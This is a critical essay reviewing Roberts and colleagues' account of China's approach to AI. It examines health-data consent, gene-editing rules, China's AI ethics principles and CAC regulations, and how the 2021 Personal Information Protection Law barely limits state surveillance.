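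The surveillance has continued, with better technology. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) cites a December 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which found that China was using language models for minority languages to deepen its monitoring of ethnic minorities at home and abroad. Roberts and colleagues were right that AI would extend the state's control over people, but they expected too much of that control to come through social credit and gave too little attention to policing.

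### Health data without consent

Roberts and colleagues argue that Western governments mostly want to use health data to improve the care of individuals, while China's government wants to use it to improve the health of the population. Chinese policy treats medical data as a national resource, which makes individual consent seem less important.

"The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence" gives the example of WeDoctor, a health company backed by Tencent. It was one of 130 companies that agreed with local governments to give rural residents free check-ups, with blood and urine tests, a blood pressure reading and an electrocardiogram. WeDoctor automatically linked the results to each patient's identification number, uploaded them to its cloud and used them to train its AI products, all without asking the patients. One of these products suggests diagnoses and treatments to village doctors,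 using a database of more than 5,000 symptoms and 2,000 diseases.

Roberts and colleagues rely on a single magazine article for this case. They write that such practices "do involve anonymisation", but data linked to an identification number is not anonymous. WeDoctor may have removed the numbers before training its models, but the paper does not make this clear. In 2021 China passed a privacy law that requires separate consent for the use of health data, with exemptions for the state, so a company could not lawfully do the same today on its own authority.

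They also try to explain how the practice might look from inside China. The country had about 1.8 doctors per 1,000 people, roughly half the average for rich countries, and primary care was poor. They refer to the "duty of easy rescue", the principle that people should help others when doing so requires little sacrifice. Perhaps people ought to share their health data if the risk is small and the wider population could benefit greatly. But a duty to help does not give a private company the right to take the data without asking, especially if the company profits from it.

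Roberts and colleagues reject the practice in the end. Ping An Good Doctor, another health company, had set up as many as 1,000 unstaffed "one-minute clinics" that gave patients an automated diagnosis, and a doctor followed up only for new customers. Roberts and colleagues also fear that if such clinics spread, automated care could become the only care for people who can't pay to see a human doctor. But in villages with no good doctor, the realistic alternative to software might be worse care or none.

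### Is too much individualism easier to correct?

Roberts and colleagues make their main argument against China's approach to health data in a single sentence. They accept that a fair policy has to balance the individual against society, but they argue that erring towards society is worse. If the rules protect individuals too much, researchers will lack useful data, but people can fix this by agreeing to share it. If the rules favour society too much, the state or a company takes the data anyway, and the people whose rights it overrode have no easy remedy. A government unsure of the right balance should therefore lean towards the individual.

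The second half of this is convincing. Patients who discover that a company has trained a model on their blood tests can hardly remove the information from it, and in China they would have had little chance of challenging a scheme their local government had approved.

The first half is weaker, because voluntary sharing can produce too little data or unrepresentative data. UK Biobank, a large British health database, invited about nine million people to take part, and only about 5.5% agreed. Those who did were healthier than the general population and less likely to smoke or live in a poor area. A model trained on data from volunteers like these could work badly for everyone else. In China, the people missing from the data might well be poor, elderly villagers, the patients that WeDoctor's tool for village doctors is supposed to help. Further consent from existing volunteers would not correct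 this.

Roberts and colleagues write that the "consensus of the individuals" can correct excessive individualism, but the phrase is ambiguous. If it means that each person consents, the problem of biased data remains. If it means collective agreement, such as a law that allows hospitals to share records, it can solve that problem but also binds people who disagree. A society that can agree in this way could also correct a policy that takes too much data. The asymmetry would then depend on whether citizens can change the rules, which has more to do with political institutions than with individualism.

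The argument does hold against WeDoctor. The objection about bias is strongest when researchers want to use millions of old records and can't contact the patients. WeDoctor's partners saw the patients in person and could have asked them. Some would have refused, and the company could have measured how they differed from the rest. The argument supports a presumption in favour of consent, but it doesn't show that consent is always enough.

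### Gene editing and population

Roberts and colleagues also thought China might soften its stance on editing human genes. In November 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of babies to protect them from HIV. The government condemned the experiment, but Roberts and colleagues thought that ambition and foreign competition made a "different response" possible in future.

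China has since become stricter. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison. The article was accepted five months later but doesn't mention the sentence. An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. In July 2024 the science ministry published ethical guidelines that ruled out clinical use of heritable gene editing.

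The evidence for the prediction was poor from the start. Roberts and colleagues cite two examples of foreign competition, an American trial of a treatment for inherited blindness and a British programme to detect disease early, but neither put pressure on China to allow edited babies. The American trial edited cells in patients' eyes, a change their children cannot inherit, and the British programme was about diagnosis.

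"The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence" describes China's population as "still rapidly expanding yet also ageing". The population was ageing, but by official figures it grew by only about 0.3% in 2019 and began to shrink in 2022. Rapid growth is also hard to reconcile with the article's own point about the stalled labour force. Correcting the mistake strengthens the article's point about elderly care, because a country with more old people and fewer workers has more reason to monitor the old with machines.

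## Do China's AI ethics and privacy rules bind the state?

Most of China's binding rules on AI apply to companies, not to the government's own use of the technology. The main exception is the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which covers state bodies but exempts them from many of its duties.

### Principles without penalties

In the Plan, the State Council set out to make China a world leader in defining ethical norms for AI. Roberts and colleagues discuss several early attempts, of which three had official backing:

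- The national standards body published a white paper in January 2018. It held that AI should serve human welfare, that someone should be accountable for it, and that developers should keep proper records of data but could still protect their intellectual property.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research body that includes leading companies and universities, issued the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019. They ask developers to do good for humanity, use AI "properly" and prepare for future threats.
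- An expert committee under the science ministry issued eight governance principles in June 2019.

*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) lists the eight principles as harmony and friendship, fairness and justice, tolerance and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. The committee also called for respect for human rights.

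Roberts and colleagues called this work "fledgling" because nobody had yet put the principles into practice. That was accurate in 2020 and remained so for documents of this kind. In September 2021 the same committee published a longer set of norms, translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*. Under these norms, organisations should not evade responsibility or underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks. But according to the OECD's database of national AI policies, the committee specified no enforcement mechanism and mentioned no punishments. The science ministry and nine other bodies went further in 2023, when they required universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review ethically sensitive research, including some work on AI.

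### Binding rules for companies

The stricter rules came mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Wang, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* that the CAC's three main AI rules, on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, rank below national laws and State Council regulations. Technical standards fill in the detail, and following a voluntary standard may help a company show that it has obeyed the law.

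| Rules | In force | Main duties of companies | Limits on the state's own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law | November 2021 | Have consent or another legal ground; collect as little as possible | Stay within legal powers; notify people, with wide exceptions |
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Let users turn off personalised recommendations; no unfair price discrimination | None on government algorithms |
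| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Label realistic fakes; tell users to get consent before editing a person's face or voice | None on government use |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Use lawful training data; follow content rules | None on internal government use |
| Facial recognition | June 2025 | Offer another way to prove identity | Cameras in public places must serve public security |
| Labels on AI content | September 2025 | Add visible and hidden labels | None on surveillance or policing |
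| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | January 2026 | No detailed duties | None; the state must support AI and strengthen supervision |

The CAC's three main rules cover online services, so they don't apply when a police force uses an algorithm to decide whom to watch. A ministry-level rule would also be a weak restraint on other ministries, let alone the Party.

The rules also give officials more information about companies and more power over them. Providers of certain algorithms must register the details with the CAC, whose registry had 2,579 entries for synthetic media, generative AI and other algorithms by August 2024. According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), companies have to keep officials informed as their technology changes, and regulators watch an app more closely the more they think it influences public opinion. But a Hong Kong lawyer told The Star that some influential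 technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft rules.

China still has no comprehensive AI law. The new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law directs the state to promote and supervise AI but does not limit the state's own use of it. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that the legislature put AI on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 without publishing an official draft. A comprehensive law could cover police and security agencies, but without a draft nobody can tell whether it would.

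### The privacy argument of 2020

Roberts and colleagues base their argument about privacy on the Personal Information Security Specification, a national standard that took effect in May 2018. DigiChina's *China's Personal Information Security Specification* (2019) describes it as detailed guidance on consent and on collecting, using and sharing personal data. The standard looked strict on paper, with a definition of sensitive information broad enough to include data that could damage a person's reputation. One commentator thought parts of the standard were more onerous than the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

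The Specification was voluntary, and one of its drafters said it was therefore not comparable to the GDPR. Roberts and his co-authors think its voluntary status matters less than it seems, because Chinese authorities often enforce policy through standards and certificates. Baidu and the payment company Alipay both had to overhaul their data policies for failing to comply with the "spirit" of the Specification.

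Roberts, Floridi and their colleagues see the exemptions as the main weakness. An organisation could collect and use data without consent for reasons of security, health or "significant public interests", a phrase that officials could interpret as they liked. They acknowledge that the GDPR also has a vague public-interest ground, but European courts can decide what the phrase means and can review legislation, whereas Chinese courts answer to the legislature and, in practice, to the Party. As a result, the Chinese government admonishes companies for collecting too much data while collecting masses of data itself. Companies that work for the government may be allowed the same latitude.

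The comparison with Europe is sound. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that had forced telecoms companies to store records of everyone's calls for possible use by the police. No Chinese court can strike down a law, so a European security exemption can be as vague as a Chinese one and still leave citizens better protected.

### What the 2021 law asks of the state

Roberts and colleagues doubted that China would soon adopt any legal protection against government intrusion. China's legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law in August 2021, fifteen months after the journal accepted their article. The law applies to state bodies and has a section on them, so the forecast was wrong about what Chinese law would contain.

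The limits themselves are loose. Suppose a police force wants to record who attends a protest. Under the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (DigiChina, 2021), it needs no consent if the data is necessary for a statutory duty (Article 13), and keeping public order is such a duty. It must follow the powers and procedures in laws or State Council regulations and collect no more than the duty requires (Article 34), but a duty as broad as public order can justify collecting a great deal. It must normally notify the protesters, but not if doing so would "impede" its work (Article 35). The same exception applies to the protesters' right to see their data (Article 45).

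The law treats cameras in a similar way. Anyone who installs facial recognition in a public place must put up signs and may use the images only for public security, unless the people filmed consent to another use (Article 26). This bars a shopping centre from using its security cameras to study its customers, but it hardly restrains the police, whose purpose is public security.

The legislature also dropped one limit on the state during drafting. DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021) analyses an earlier draft, which barred state bodies from disclosing personal data, or passing it to other state bodies, without consent or specific legal authority. The final law's section on state bodies has no such rule. A general article on sharing data still requires consent, but the exception for statutory duties probably covers much of the data agencies would want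 to send each other.

Enforcement favours the state more than the rules do. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual revenue. When a state body breaks it, a higher authority or the data regulator orders it to correct the problem, and the responsible officials face discipline. Mondaq's *China's GDPR Is Coming* describes this arrangement in the second draft, and the final law kept it. Lawsuits against the government are possible but difficult. DigiChina notes that in December 2020 the top court added privacy disputes to its list of civil cases but not to its list of cases against government agencies, and judges are reluctant to hear cases that touch national security.

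Two cases from the summer of 2022 show how enforcement differs between companies and the state. The Cyberspace Administration of China fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws, including the new Personal Information Protection Law. In Zhengzhou, officials turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 people red, which stopped them from travelling. Many of them were bank customers trying to recover their frozen savings. After a public outcry, the city's disciplinary authorities punished five officials. The victims did not have to wait for a court, but they had no control over the process, and it would not have helped them if senior leaders had approved of the red codes.

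The analysis in DigiChina is more hopeful. It cites convictions of government staff, including police, for leaking or selling private data, and argues that legal checks on the ordinary work of government are beginning to emerge. The law can restrain an official who misuses data for private gain, or an agency that collects more than its superiors want, but it offers little protection against surveillance that the leadership has ordered.

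*FRT Regulation in China*, a chapter on facial recognition technology, describes the same imbalance as an "asymmetric regulatory model" and traces it to preferences that predate the recent data laws. When regulators later proposed guidelines on sensitive data, analysts told the *South China Morning Post* that these could help companies protect privacy but would not limit government access (Liang, *China wants to fine-tune personal data protection*). China's data protection law is stricter on companies than the GDPR in one respect, because it leaves out "legitimate interests", a ground that lets European companies process some data without consent (Future of Privacy Forum, *China's New Comprehensive Data Protection Law*). Roberts and his co-authors correctly expected limits on the government to depend mainly on what it wanted, though they were wrong that China would not write such limits into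 law.

### Do people in China care less about privacy?

In 2018 Baidu's Robin Li said that Chinese people were less sensitive about privacy and often willing to trade it for convenience, safety and efficiency. Chinese social media users were furious. Roberts and colleagues use the episode to correct Western commentators who shared Li's view. They also cite an Internet Society of China survey in which 54% of respondents called the problem of personal data breaches "severe", and a China Consumers Association survey in which 85% said they had experienced a data leak.

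The 85% figure measures what happened to people rather than their opinion of it. Neither survey shows how people feel about the government holding their data. The best-known protests of the time were also about companies. The timeline in MERICS (2023) includes a backlash against ZAO, an app that put users' faces into film clips, and China's first civil lawsuit over facial recognition, which a law professor brought against a wildlife park.

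In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) cite the article for their claim that in Chinese culture concern over moral decline "outweighs the concerns for privacy". The article makes no such comparison. The survey on moral decline compared concern in China with the global average, not with concern about privacy, and the article's discussion of privacy argues against the idea that Chinese people are indifferent to it.

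The best evidence on what Chinese scholars think comes from *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (2022). Zhu coded every ethical issue raised in 262 papers on AI ethics from leading Chinese social science journals, nearly all published in 2019 and 2020. Privacy came up most often (99 codes), followed by equality (95) and threats to human agency (88). The scholars proposed new legislation (69 codes) more often than ethical principles (52). Among existing guidelines, they cited the GDPR 43 times and Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics 37 times, but the government's eight principles only 21 times.

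Roberts and his co-authors expected Chinese principles to put more weight on social responsibility and the community, and less on individual rights. The scholars in Zhu's sample worried most about an individual right, which counts against part of this expectation. But it was partly right, because the scholars treated equality mostly as a matter for society as a whole, such as unequal access to technology or the power of monopolies, and rarely analysed discrimination by sex, age or race.

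Zhu also found that the papers contained very little about the government, with hardly any discussion of state facial recognition or social credit. Most of the scandals they covered were foreign. Google came up 41 times and Facebook 32, compared with eight for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and five for Baidu. Zhu suggests that authors may have avoided domestic cases or that journals may have filtered them out. Zhu also quotes a Tsinghua law professor who wrote, in an article that was later censored, that critical intellectuals were no longer welcome. If either explanation is right, the papers show that Chinese scholars care about privacy, but not how far they would apply the argument to the state if they could. Zhu has since written a handbook chapter, *Tensions and contradictions in China's approach to AI governance* (2026), with Roberts, the 2021 article's lead author, and Ibrahim.

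### By whose standards?

Roberts and colleagues say outsiders should try to understand China's approach from a Chinese perspective as well as a Western one. They then judge the approach by human rights, and describe the "nature and scope" of those rights as universally accepted.

Fung and Etienne give a reason to doubt that. They compare the eight Chinese principles with an EU expert group's requirements for trustworthy AI, and argue that the two sides use the same words to mean different things. The European experts wrote that AI must be fair, and were thinking of people who might suffer because of their gender, ethnicity or disability. The Chinese committee asked developers to remove prejudice "as much as possible" and wanted to narrow the gaps between regions. The Europeans wanted to protect privacy from both companies and the state, whereas the Chinese principles cover only companies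 and criminals, and the state "retains full access". Fung and Etienne say that Chinese citizens readily accept this, and attribute their acceptance to a Confucian tradition of trusting the heads of family and state.

The paper's point about meanings is a good one, but its Confucian explanation is weak. The paper itself notes that people in Japan, which has a similar heritage, have little trust in their government. South Korea also has a strong Confucian tradition, yet the EU accepts Korean data protection as equivalent to its own. Chinese citizens may well trust their government with data, but they have also had few chances to withhold it.

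*China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (Guangyu Qiao-Franco, 2022) offers a different explanation. It traces Chinese thinking on AI ethics to a fairly stable group of people from government, universities and companies who learn from one another as they work on shared problems. The government cultivates and leads the group. On this account, Chinese AI ethics can change as the group learns, which fits Chen and Xu's view that companies and society help to shape the rules. The government's influence over who takes part may also explain why the principles cover developers so much more than the police. Qiao-Franco also presented the work as *A community-of-practice approach to understanding Chinese policymaking on AI ethics* (2023).

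Human rights can still serve as a standard, but not on the grounds that they are "universally accepted", because governments disagree about their scope. China signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 and has never ratified it. The dispute extends to global AI governance. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for a "people-centered approach" to AI, which The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* dismisses as largely self-serving. Yaqiu Wang objects that China's proposals for global AI governance put state control first and give little attention to anyone outside government. A right can be valid even if some governments reject it, but then Roberts and his co-authors need to argue for its validity, and they give only a footnote to a work on Confucianism and human rights.

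"The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence" could have made much of its case without a universal standard. China's constitution protects personal dignity and the confidentiality of correspondence, its eight AI principles call for respect for human rights, and since 2021 the law has barred state bodies from collecting more data than their duties require. Critics can ask whether mass surveillance in Xinjiang meets those commitments, and the government can't dismiss the question as one based on foreign standards.
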